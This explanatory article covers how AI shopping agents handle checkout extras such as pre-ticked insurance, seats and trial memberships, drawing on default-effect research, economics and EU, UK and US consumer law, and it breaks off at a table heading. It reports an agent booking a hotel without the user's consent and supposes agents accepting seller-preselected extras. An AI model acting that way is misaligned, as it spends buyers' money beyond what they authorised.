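# Which Checkout Extras an AI Shopping Agent Should Not Accept on Its Own

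## What is an incidental purchase decision, and what can an agent do with one?

An AI shopping agent is a system that can complete a purchase for someone else. It finds the product, fills in the delivery and card details and places the order, either by operating a shop's website or by exchanging structured messages with the shop's computers. The buyer is the person the agent shops for, who also pays. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent to the buyer, such as Meta, which introduced its assistant Muse in September 2026. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a UK government analysis, distinguishes agents, which perceive their surroundings, decide and act, from chatbots, which give answers and leave the person to act on them.

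An incidental purchase decision is a decision about an extra that the buyer's instructions did not expressly settle. An extra is anything offered with the main purchase that adds a charge, a commitment or a consent. The main purchase is what the buyer asked for, such as a flight, a laptop or a pair of shoes. The buyer may have already settled some extras, either by asking for one, such as a cabin bag, or by giving a standing instruction, which is a preference or limit set in advance for future purchases ("never pay for a seat reservation").

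A buyer who asks for the cheapest flight has given a strong hint about more expensive fares, and an agent may be right to act on it, but the buyer has not considered a refundable ticket and expressly turned it down. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that consumer law presumes a person deliberates somewhere in the transaction, a premise that may collapse once agents do the shopping. The premise is weakest for incidental decisions, because the buyer has at least thought about the flight, while quite possibly nobody has thought about the insurance.

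### Agent purchases in late 2026

Agents that complete purchases are a small but fast-growing part of online shopping. They made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million of agent orders over those days, which Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares with the $40 billion of payments of all kinds it processed over the same period a year earlier. That is about one part in two thousand. Growth figures are enormous because agent orders started close to zero. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, counted 197 times as many agent orders on its own network as in the 2025 peak season, and Muse placed just over half of them in the last week of November (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). Many people use AI only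 to look for things. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Access is also uneven, since Amazon blocks Muse, as NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) notes. The purchases agents do make are often travel. Flights, trips and lodging made up more than 40% of agent spending in Stripe's data for early to mid-November, before retail overtook them on Black Friday, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026).

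### The kinds of extra

Some extras cost money at checkout. The most familiar are insurance and warranties, where the buyer pays now for a promise of payment or repair if something goes wrong. The value of that promise depends on facts the checkout page does not show, such as what cover the buyer already has. An upgrade replaces the main purchase with a more expensive version, such as a flexible fare or a larger hard drive. Unlike the other extras, delivery is necessary for physical goods unless the shop allows collection, so the buyer only has to decide which delivery option to choose and at what price. Donations and tips go to a charity or to staff, and the buyer gets nothing in return beyond the satisfaction of giving.

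Subscriptions and trials often cost nothing on the day of purchase. Many are negative options, deals where the buyer's silence counts as agreement to be charged, as when a free trial renews. Credit offers, such as three instalments or a store card, also delay payment, and accepting one makes the buyer a borrower. The seller may also offer to charge a foreign card in the cardholder's own currency, at a rate that the seller's side sets.

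Data consents, such as permission to send marketing, pass an email address to "partners", or store a card for next time, have no price. An agent that judged extras by the checkout total would see no difference between granting and refusing these consents, or between taking and declining a free trial.

### How an agent shops

An agent uses a website roughly as a person does. It reads the page, clicks a button or fills in a field, reads the next page, and repeats this until the payment has gone through. It therefore encounters the same boxes and banners, in the same order, that the seller laid out for human customers.

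The other route skips the page. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created for orders of this kind, and OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* gives the sequence for purchases inside ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT sends the seller a list of items, and the seller returns the full state of the order, with prices, taxes, delivery options, totals and links to the terms.
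2. Each change, such as a new address or a faster delivery, goes to the seller as an update, and the seller returns the full state again.
3. When the customer clicks "Buy", ChatGPT sends the payment details and the seller creates the order.

Each charge arrives as a labelled entry, so software can compare the order with the buyer's request line by line, which is much harder on a cluttered page. But the order can still include defaults, which are options that take effect if nobody changes them. In one of OpenAI's examples, the seller offers standard delivery in four to five days and express delivery in one to two days at five times the price, with standard already selected. Switching to express nearly doubles the order total. The default probably suits most buyers, but the seller's system could have preselected express instead.

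Google's rival standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, has a procedure for going back to the buyer. Under its *Checkout Capability* (2026), each error message from the seller carries a label showing who must resolve it. The agent's platform fixes some errors itself. Others need the buyer's input or review, and for those the platform gives the buyer a link to continue the checkout personally. In an example from the protocol's documents, the platform corrects an invalid phone number, the buyer schedules a delivery slot, and the buyer reviews a high-value order. This mechanism is useful, but it can miss unwanted extras because the seller attaches the labels, and an unwanted warranty that leaves the order complete and payable need not produce an error.

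For now, most agent orders go through web pages. On Forter's network, 80% of agent orders went through stores' own pages in the week of 23 November 2026, and 20% went through protocols. The pages' share had been only 15% in the week of 7 September. Meta's Muse arrived between those weeks, and it works through store pages even though Meta helped create one of the protocols. One company's network is not the whole market, but a swing of that size means that agents now usually encounter extras on checkout pages built to sell to people.

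### How an extra reaches the order

The same insurance policy can end up in an order in several ways, and the practical difference between them is what happens if the agent does nothing.

An offered extra stays out of the order until someone adds it. Doing nothing means not buying. (Some pages insist on a yes or a no before they let the customer continue. So long as "no" is free, the extra is still only an offer.)

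The shopper pays for a pre-selected extra unless someone removes it. The usual form is a ticked box, but a highlighted fare or a seat already assigned for a fee works the same way.

A seller can also add an extra, such as a handling fee or an accessory, to the basket without mentioning it on any earlier page. Researchers call this sneaking, a dark pattern that adds or hides costs, items or commitments without clear consent. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. Pre-selection can amount to sneaking when the box is easy to miss, but many defaults are harmless, including the cheap delivery in OpenAI's example.

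The last type is a forced choice with no free option. If a shop charges for all three of its delivery speeds, the customer must pick one or the main purchase fails.

An agent that has no policy on extras and presses "continue" wherever it can would buy whatever the seller had pre-ticked or added without asking, miss everything that was only offered, and get stuck where the seller required a choice. What it bought would depend on the seller's layout, regardless of what the buyer wanted.

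### Decline, choose, ask and report

An agent can respond to an extra in three ways before it pays. It can decline, leaving the extra out or removing it if the seller has pre-selected it. It can choose, making the decision without the buyer, for instance by picking the cheapest of three delivery speeds or by accepting a seat. Or it can ask the buyer to decide.

Declining, choosing and asking can each go wrong. An agent that declines may lose something the buyer would have wanted and cannot get later at the same price. An agent that chooses may spend the buyer's money on something the buyer would have refused, and the provider's interests may influence the choice. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of running Muse, which is free to use, from transaction fees at checkout. If such fees rise with the size of the order, a provider earns slightly more from each extra its agent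 accepts. Asking takes the buyer's time, and a fare can go up before the buyer reads the question. An agent that asks about everything also hands back most of the work the buyer wanted to avoid.

When the seller requires a choice and no option is free, the agent cannot decline the extra without giving up the main purchase, so it has to choose an option or ask the user.

Reporting means telling the buyer afterwards what the agent declined or chose, and why. A report accompanies declining or choosing, but it cannot replace asking, because the buyer reads it after the payment has gone through. NPR mentions a user who complained that an agent had booked a hotel without consent. A prompt and honest message would have helped that user cancel the booking, if the hotel allowed it, but the agent would still have made the booking without permission.

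### A flight to Lisbon

This example booking and its prices are invented. A buyer with a UK card writes to a shopping agent: "Book the cheapest direct return flight to Lisbon on these dates, with one cabin bag, up to €200." The agent finds the flight and goes to the airline's website. A protocol order is less likely here because Google's protocol checkout covers eligible products in the United States, Canada and Australia, and the Universal Commerce Protocol overview names lodging and food as the first new industries it is expanding to. By the time the agent reaches the payment page, it has encountered the following items.

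| Item | How it reaches the order | Cost today | Cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct return fare | Buyer asked for it | €134 | None |
| One cabin bag | Buyer asked for it | €24 | None |
| Travel insurance | Pre-selected | €19 | None |
| Seat reservation | Pre-selected | €11 | None |
| Donation | Pre-selected | €2 | None |
| Membership | Pre-selected | Free for 30 days | €59.99 a year |
| Flexible fare | Offered | €28 on top of the fare | None |
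| Payment in pounds | Offered | A rate 4% worse | None |

To follow the buyer's instruction, the agent needs to buy only the fare and the bag, which together cost €158. The airline sells the bag as an extra, but the buyer explicitly asked for it, so buying it is not an incidental decision. Each of the other six items requires an incidental decision.

Suppose the agent accepts everything the airline has pre-selected. The insurance, seat and donation add €32 and the membership adds nothing today, so the card is charged €190, which is within the €200 limit. If the agent also agrees to pay in pounds, the cost rises to the equivalent of €197.60, which is still within the limit. The agent can combine the four extras with a fixed price today (insurance, seat, donation and flexible fare) in sixteen ways, including taking none, and twelve of these keep the order at or below €200.

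So a spending cap alone does not protect this buyer. New payment tools do include caps. For example, OpenAI's Wallet, which the company unveiled in November 2026, lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets, as Wahba describes. Such a limit would stop a €400 ticket but not the €190 order, because the cap is €42 above the price of what the buyer asked for, and any extra that fits within that €42 can pass. The membership would pass even without that gap, because its first charge of €59.99 falls due after 30 days, when the agent has already checked the total against the limit and paid. That charge would bring the cost of the errand to €249.99.

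## Why do defaults and late charges work on people?

An airline that ticks the insurance box in advance relies on people's well-documented tendency to keep the default. Late charges work similarly, because a shopper who has already chosen a ticket may pay a total that would have put them off at the start. An AI agent does not get bored or grow attached to a seat, but whether these designs work on it depends on why they work on people, and psychologists have more than one explanation.

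### How much a default changes

Car insurance provides an early example. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue after an accident and a more expensive one that kept the full right. The limited right was the default in New Jersey and the full right was the default in Pennsylvania, and most drivers in both states kept the default. The states differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference in drivers' choices the default caused. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) also reports experiments with hypothetical policies, in which the framing of an offer led people to make choices that broke basic rules of probability and value.

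*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from experiments covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the option was already selected, with an opt-in version, where people had to select it themselves. Pre-selection raised uptake by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average increase was 27 percentage points. If 20 passengers in 100 would tick an empty insurance box, an average effect would leave 47 of them insured when the box starts out ticked. Defaults also had more effect on purchases than on other decisions, perhaps because people hold weaker preferences about what they buy.

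The 58 results behind this average vary very widely. Defaults clearly worked in 46, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two, and almost none of this variation was due to sampling chance. One factor is time. In four experiments, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that people with less time to decide relied more on defaults that make something happen unless someone stops it. A pre-ticked box may therefore work better next to a timer showing when a fare expires.

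Published results may also overstate the effect, because experiments that worked are easier to publish. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. A standard correction added estimates for eight missing studies, which raised the average effect to 0.80, but the researchers advised caution because the results vary so much.

Later work on nudges in general was much less favourable. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, and a default is one kind. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies. When they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they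 used only the most precise estimate from each study. They called the evidence on that group undecided and gave no separate figure for defaults.

An average near zero can hide large effects in particular places, and in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* the same researchers conceded that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the correction assumes true effects spread symmetrically around their average, so the many positive results imply a matching set of unpublished negative ones. If most nudges instead do very little and a few do a lot, those negative results need not exist, and we can't tell from the data which is the case. Even under the model that Maier and colleagues used, the effects in the expected direction average 0.26. Neither zero nor 27 points, which may well be too high, is therefore a good forecast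 for a checkout box.

### Pressure and late fees

A single large experiment avoids the problem of averaging unlike things. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered representative samples of American consumers a service of doubtful value. People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw a neutral page, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive patterns made people angry, so the mild ones are probably better for business. The four ticked boxes on the Lisbon booking are mild dark patterns.

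The best evidence on late charges comes from StubHub, an American ticket resale site. Until August 2015, the site showed the full price from the first page. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes a test it then ran on several million visitors. Half of the American visitors kept seeing full prices, while the other half saw prices without StubHub's fee, roughly 15%, until they reached the checkout.

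Visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more over the ten days of the test. They were 14% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent about 5% more, partly because they chose better seats. Hiding a percentage fee makes every ticket look cheaper, but it hides the most money on expensive tickets.

Many people did notice the fee. Visitors who saw it late were 19% more likely to click on a ticket and then 45% less likely to complete the purchase at the final step. Enough of them still bought tickets that StubHub made much more money, and it later moved the whole site to late fees. Experience helped only a little. Visitors with ten or more earlier visits spent 15% more when the fee came late, compared with almost 22% more for newcomers.

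In a study of a German cinema, however, hiding the surcharge for 3D films until the checkout did not change sales. More customers started a purchase, but more also gave up. Blake and colleagues cite this result and argue that it does not hold for online shopping generally. One plausible reason for the difference is that a cinema customer has usually picked the film already, while a StubHub visitor compares hundreds of seats and would have to start the search again.

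StubHub's fee was compulsory, so declining extras would not have avoided it. The only defence is to compare final totals. An agent that compares first-page prices instead can make the same mistake as StubHub's customers, even without human psychology. Suppose a second airline sold the same Lisbon trip for €150 with a cabin bag included. The agent would pick the €134 ticket, add the €24 bag and pay €158, which is €8 more.

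### Which causes could an agent share?

Researchers usually attribute default effects to effort, implied recommendation and loss aversion. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders score how strongly each study's design would trigger each of these factors. Higher scores for implied recommendation and loss aversion were associated with larger default effects, but higher scores for effort were not.

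The finding on effort is weaker than it looks, because few of the studies made opting out hard, as real designers do. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began to require a notarised statement. In a field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that varied the cookie banners they saw on ordinary websites. Putting some options one more click away affected their choices more than any purely visual trick.

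The effort of changing a default could also affect an agent, although software does not get tired. Every extra page takes time and computing power and is another chance for something to break. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing purchases quickly may unintentionally teach it to leave default boxes unchanged. An agent can also miss a "no thanks" link that appears only after a click, because it never loads the page that contains it.

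People also read a default as advice. They infer that whoever designed the form thinks the selected option suits them, and they follow the advice less when they distrust the source. This explanation seems the most likely to apply to AI agents too, because a language model works from the words on the page, and "recommended" or "most popular" beside a ticked box looks like relevant information. Unless its instructions identify who wrote those words and who profits from them, the model may treat them as impartial advice, though only tests on agents can show how often that happens.

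Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Once a seat is in the basket, removing it feels like giving it up. Of the causes discussed here, this one should carry over least to an agent, which has no seat to lose, although a model trained on human writing might still copy the reasoning when it reads a warning that the customer is about to "lose" protection. The buyer is still loss-averse, so an agent that writes "Shall I remove the travel insurance?" passes on the effect of the airline's default by presenting the insurance as something the buyer already has.

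### Is a seller's default evidence of what the buyer wants?

A default may be good evidence of what shoppers want. Sellers see thousands of orders and know what people usually pick, and a shop that pre-selected things nobody wanted would have to deal with returns and complaints. An agent that ignored every default would lose this information.

An agent can learn about a buyer from a default only if the seller would have set it differently for a different buyer. Suppose one passenger in five wants travel insurance. If an airline ticks the box for everybody, the chance that a passenger with a ticked box wants insurance is still one in five. If the airline instead ticked the box for 80% of the passengers who want insurance and only 20% of those who do not, then out of 100 passengers it would tick the box for 16 who want it and 16 who do not, and a tick would raise the chance to one in two. To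 do this, the airline would have to know something about each passenger and be willing to leave the box empty for people who might have paid by accident.

"Most of our customers travel insured" is weak evidence of demand if the insurance box starts out ticked, because the default produced some of those sales. The figure would be stronger evidence if it came from a page where customers had to add the insurance themselves.

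When a shop pre-selects an option that earns it less, the default is some evidence of what ordinary buyers want. In OpenAI's example, the shop pre-selects the cheaper delivery and gives up an easy sale. That default doesn't show what a particular buyer needs, such as one who needs the order for a wedding on Saturday. Defaults that make the seller money are close to worthless as evidence, because the seller has reason to set them whatever the buyer wants.

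### Who pays for the cheap fare?

Economists have a reason to doubt that every buyer would save money if agents removed unwanted extras for everyone. The standard model comes from Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). It covers markets where sellers advertise a main product and make their money on extras that some customers do not think about in advance.

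Suppose a flight costs the airline €100 to supply. The airline also sells an extra that costs it nothing, for €30, and half the passengers end up buying it. With no competition on the fare, the airline would simply keep the money. With strong competition, airlines cut fares to attract passengers who will buy the extra, until no profit is left:

fare = cost of the flight − (share who accept × profit on the extra) = 100 − (0.5 × 30) = €85

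Inattentive passengers, who accept the extra, pay €115, and careful passengers pay €85. The average is €100, so the airline breaks even, and the inattentive passengers pay €15 of each careful passenger's flight.

Gabaix and Laibson show that a rival could not end this practice by charging €100 with no paid extras and advertising the other airlines' trick. A passenger who learns about the trick does best by booking the €85 fare and refusing the extra, so the rival would have paid to educate someone else's customer. No airline therefore has a reason to educate passengers, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

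Refusing takes some effort, and the argument holds only if passengers mind that effort less than losing the €15 saving. If finding and clearing the box bothered them as much as paying €20, careful passengers would choose the honest fare.

Agents that decline for their users change the share who accept. With everything else fixed, prices move like this:

| Share of passengers who accept the extra | Fare | Total for those who accept | Total for those who decline |
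|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €85 | €115 | €85 |
| 25% | €92.50 | €122.50 | €92.50 |
| 10% | €97 | €127 | €97 |
| 0% | €100 | Nobody accepts | €100 |

When nobody accepts the extra, the fare returns to €100. Passengers who used to pay €115 save €15 but lose an extra they may have valued. Passengers who always declined pay €15 more than before, though they no longer have to look for the box. The airlines make no profit in either case.

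In the middle rows, only some of the inattentive passengers get agents. If this cuts the inattentive share of passengers from half to a quarter, those who get agents pay €92.50 instead of €115, while the inattentive passengers without agents pay €122.50. Agents also make this pricing harder to displace, because an honest airline can no longer attract their users by sparing them the effort of refusing extras. People without agents could therefore be worst off while only some shoppers have them.

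These results depend on three assumptions. First, competition must push the profit from the extra into lower fares, and an airline alone on its route has less reason to cut its fare. Second, the extra must stay at €30, whereas Gabaix and Laibson expect sellers to invent new extras as customers learn to avoid the old ones. Third, people must be accepting the extra through inattention. If half the passengers want a window seat, agents that decline it for everyone do harm that isn't counted in the calculation.

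The assumption most likely to fail is that sellers cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. In the paper's hotel example, Hilton would turn away guests who avoid the costly extras, but it cannot identify them. Shopping agents may be easier to identify than thrifty guests. Amazon already blocks Muse, possibly for other reasons, and an airline that recognised agents could charge them €100 while showing people €85.

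None of this is a reason for an agent to accept an extra its user does not want, because accepting costs that user another €30 at any fare in the table. Careful shoppers also have little claim to keep the discount, given who funds it. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns, so a market that relies on them may well move money from people with less schooling to people with more. In the model, though, consumers save less than the total price of the unwanted extras that agents remove, because part of it comes back as higher fares.

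### Good defaults and active choice

Defaults can also benefit the people who keep them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The same kind of effect sells travel insurance, but most employees have a use for retirement savings and can reverse the decision, and the employer earns no commission from those who forget to opt out.

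Defaults are unavoidable, even for shopping agents, because something has to happen when people do not answer. If a provider programs its agent to decline insurance, then declining is the default for every buyer who never opens the settings, and the research on human defaults suggests that many never will. A provider that earned more from larger orders would face the same temptation as the airline, and its buyers would be less likely to notice, since they might never see the page on which the agent left the box ticked.

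The alternative to a default is active choice, where nothing is preselected and people cannot submit the form until they answer. Active choice is most useful when people want different things and whoever runs the form cannot tell who wants what. Any default will then be wrong for a large group, and some of that group will keep it out of inertia. An agent can also learn something about the buyer from an answer, but not from silence.

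The drawback of active choice is that someone has to choose. It works badly when people know little about the subject, or when nearly everyone would give the same answer, as with the €2 donation to a charity the buyer has never heard of. It is harder to tell from this evidence how active choice compares with a good default, because the Jachimowicz analysis left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice.

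The agent can use both approaches for the Lisbon booking. It can start with only the fare and the bag in the basket, whatever the airline has ticked, so that a buyer who says nothing pays for no other extras. If one extra seems worth asking about, the agent can offer a choice between two outcomes, such as "€158 without travel insurance or €177 with it?", with neither preselected.

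## What must a seller obtain before charging for an extra?

Under EU law, an airline must start with nothing in the basket that the customer did not put there, as the agent does in the Lisbon example. The UK kept that rule when it left the EU, and the US adopted a similar one for air tickets in 2011. The three legal systems differ more on other purchases, most of all on subscriptions. All these rules govern the seller's conduct. They can determine whether the airline may keep the €19 for travel insurance, but the agent has to work out whether this buyer wanted the insurance.

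### Extra payments in the EU

Article 22 of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive sets the general rule. Before a contract binds the consumer, the trader must seek "express consent" to any payment beyond the price agreed for the main purchase. If the trader instead infers consent from a default that the consumer had to reject to avoid paying, the consumer can claim the money back. An airline that charged for an extra through a pre-ticked box would owe a refund even if the box were in large type at the top of the page.

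Under Article 22, a seller can hardly rely on the customer having seen a total of €190 and pressed "Pay", because paying a total built from defaults shows only that the customer did not change them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained why in *Planet49* (2019), a case about a website that had pre-ticked the box allowing tracking cookies. The Court observed that someone who leaves such a box ticked may not have read the text beside it, or even noticed the box. Under the same judgment, a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to tracking either, even though the tracking costs the customer nothing.

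Article 22 is harder to apply when every option costs money. If a shop charges for every delivery speed and pre-selects the cheapest, the customer cannot avoid paying by rejecting the default. If it pre-selects express delivery, the difference between the express price and the cheapest one is arguably an extra payment the customer never agreed to.

Under Article 27, a consumer owes nothing for things supplied without an order, and failing to reply does not count as consent. In *Wind Tre* (2018), Italian phone companies had sold SIM cards with voicemail and mobile internet already switched on. The Court held that this could be unsolicited supply if the companies had not told customers beforehand about the services and their cost. The customers had asked for a SIM card, as the Lisbon buyer asked for a flight, but that did not mean they had ordered everything that came with it.

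As adopted, the directive did not cover contracts for financial services, including insurance. For flights, an older rule fills much of that gap.

### Air fares and the ebookers case

Article 23 of Regulation 1008/2008, the EU's law on air services, requires the displayed price to include every unavoidable charge from the start. Sellers must also describe optional supplements clearly at the beginning of the booking, and customers must accept them on an "opt-in" basis. The rule covers flights leaving from EU airports, and the UK version covers flights leaving from UK airports, so one of them applies to the Lisbon booking if the trip starts in the EU or the UK.

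The company ebookers sold flights through a German website. After a customer picked a flight, the site showed a running total that already included cancellation insurance, and customers who did not want it had to opt out. The company collected one sum and passed the premium to an independent insurer. A German consumer association sued, and the main dispute was whether insurance from another company could be an optional supplement to an air fare.

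In July 2012 the Court of Justice decided that the rule could cover insurance supplied by another company (case C-112/11), because the insurance was connected with the flight and the seller charged for it together with the fare as part of one total. Any other reading would have let a seller escape the rule by having someone else supply the extra. The judgment therefore covers a travel agency's pre-ticked box as well as an airline's. It does not obviously cover a donation, which has little to do with the flight, and a customer charged for one would have to rely on Article 22.

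An extra is optional only if the customer can avoid it. In a 2020 case about Ryanair, the Court held that a check-in fee belongs in the advertised price when the airline offers no free way to check in. When an agent compares fares, the first price it reads should therefore include any unavoidable charge.

### The UK rules

The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 turned Article 22 into domestic law and made it more explicit. Under regulation 40, a consumer does not owe an additional payment unless the trader first obtained express consent. Leaving a default option unchanged does not count as consent, and the regulation's example is a pre-ticked box on a website. The trader must repay any additional payment it collected without express consent. Like the directive as first adopted, the regulations exclude insurance contracts, which have separate selling rules.

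The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds broader duties through its rules on unfair commercial practices, which took effect in April 2025. They forbid misleading or aggressive conduct likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. They also ban some practices outright, including demanding payment for products the consumer did not request. An offer with a price must state the total, including compulsory fees, so revealing a fee late, as StubHub did, would break the rules.

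The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, can enforce these rules without going to court. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* puts the maximum fine at 10% of global turnover. The CMA issued guidance for businesses in March 2026, and HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the CMA considers the Act to cover the actions of a company's AI agent just as it covers those of its staff. An agent provider could therefore break the law itself, for example if its agent misled buyers about an extra that earned the provider a fee. It is less clear how the rules apply to an agent that shops for a consumer, and CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the answers "uncertain and untested".

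The Act's chapter on subscriptions requires a trader to give the key terms before the contract, send a reminder before a free trial becomes a paid plan, and make it simple to leave. The trader can still charge a customer who does not respond to the reminder. The customer gets 14 days to cancel at the start and another 14 after the trial converts or a contract renews for a year or more. These duties may not cover a trial taken out in 2026, because the Act leaves their start date to separate regulations and the government has moved its target from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

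### Express informed consent in the US

The US has no federal statute equivalent to Article 22 for purchases in general. For air tickets, a 2011 Department of Transportation rule barred airlines and ticket agents from adding an optional service that the customer would have to opt out of. For other purchases, a one-off charge that nobody authorised can be an unfair practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to prove the harm in each case.

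Congress was stricter about negative options, such as free trials that renew. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA, a seller that uses one online must:

1. disclose all the material terms clearly before it obtains the customer's billing information;
2. obtain the customer's "express informed consent" before it charges the card or account;
3. provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

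The seller must disclose the terms before taking the card number, so a site that takes the number for a pair of shoes and then mentions a monthly membership has already missed the first step for that membership. ROSCA also requires companies that make an offer just after someone has bought from another shop to collect the full card number from the customer again and get an additional confirming action, such as a click. The first shop may not pass on the card details. An agent that stores a card and fills it in whenever a form asks would remove much of that protection, because retyping the number was meant to make a person stop and think.

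The statute does not define express informed consent. The FTC's case against Amazon tested the phrase at enormous scale.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and then made cancelling difficult. Much of the complaint concerned the checkout, where shoppers saw a prominent button offering free delivery and a much less visible link for refusing it. In some versions, the button for continuing with the order did not make clear that it also started a membership.

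These customers had clicked a button, so a rule that covered only pre-ticked boxes would not have protected many of them. ROSCA requires consent to be both express and informed, and people who think they are choosing a delivery speed have not knowingly agreed to a subscription.

In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms during enrolment and make cancellation easy.

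A settlement sets no precedent on how much a customer has to understand. The judge's ruling on the order of disclosure carries more weight, but it covers only part of the FTC's case. The clear "decline" button may be the most useful result for a shopping agent, since an agent looking for the next step could easily have pressed the prominent button and joined.

### The failed federal rule and California's law

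The FTC had tried to set more exact requirements. Its negative option rule of October 2024, often called "click to cancel", would have required sellers to obtain consent to the negative option separately from the rest of the transaction, so one press of "Pay" could not have covered both a purchase and a renewing membership. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large costs. In early 2026 the FTC began again with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which is a non-binding request for comments.

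ROSCA and state laws remain in force. The Amazon settlement under ROSCA came eleven weeks after the court's decision. California's automatic renewal law is among the most detailed state laws. Since July 2025 it has required "express affirmative consent" to the renewal terms, and sellers must keep proof for at least three years. They must also send a reminder before a free trial ends, but only if the trial lasts more than 31 days, so the requirement doesn't cover the Lisbon membership's 30-day trial.

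### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the new rules would apply in the autumn of 2029.

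Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and an annex would list designs that are always unlawful. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), citing Euronews' account of the text before publication, reports that pre-ticked add-ons are among the ten listed designs. Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive already makes sellers repay such charges, so the bigger change would be in enforcement. Few people will pursue a €2 donation, but under the new act the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission can now only coordinate national authorities in such cases. The act would replace the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but the Consumer Rights Directive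 would stay, with amendments that the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as targeted.

For subscriptions, the proposal goes further than the UK or the US. Under Article 20, a seller would have to remind the customer before a free trial becomes a paid contract and obtain active acceptance of the change (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*). A customer who ignored the reminder would owe nothing, and so would avoid the €59.99 charge even if the agent had accepted the Lisbon membership. Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines such duties, including interface design, which should make it harder for sellers to hide the acceptance in another click.

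The proposal also addresses shopping agents directly. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, describes Articles 26 and 27, which cover software that can make decisions with legal effect for a consumer without human intervention. A company offering such a system would have to make the consumer choose one of three settings at first use:

- the consumer confirms every contract;
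- the consumer confirms only certain contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price;
- the agent concludes contracts alone.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the basic contract information, including the price and the seller's identity.

Requiring people to choose a setting stops the provider from choosing a default for them. But the three settings apply to whole contracts, and the problem with the Lisbon booking is the extras within a single contract. In the middle setting, a €200 maximum, like any other spending cap, would still let the agent accept extras that fit under it. A buyer who confirmed every contract would see the price, but €190 for "return flight to Lisbon" could look reasonable unless the agent also listed the insurance, seat, donation and membership.

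Early commentary on the proposal has not resolved this. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome parts of the text but leave its protection against problems with AI agents for later study. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users. That criticism applies to the agent settings, because a buyer would have to foresee at first use what kinds of extras later purchases might include.

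### Did the airline break the law, and should the agent accept?

The table shows how current EU and UK law applies to the Lisbon booking. The last column is for a buyer who has given no instructions beyond the original message.

| Item | Has the airline done what the law requires? | What the agent should put in the order |
|---|---|---|
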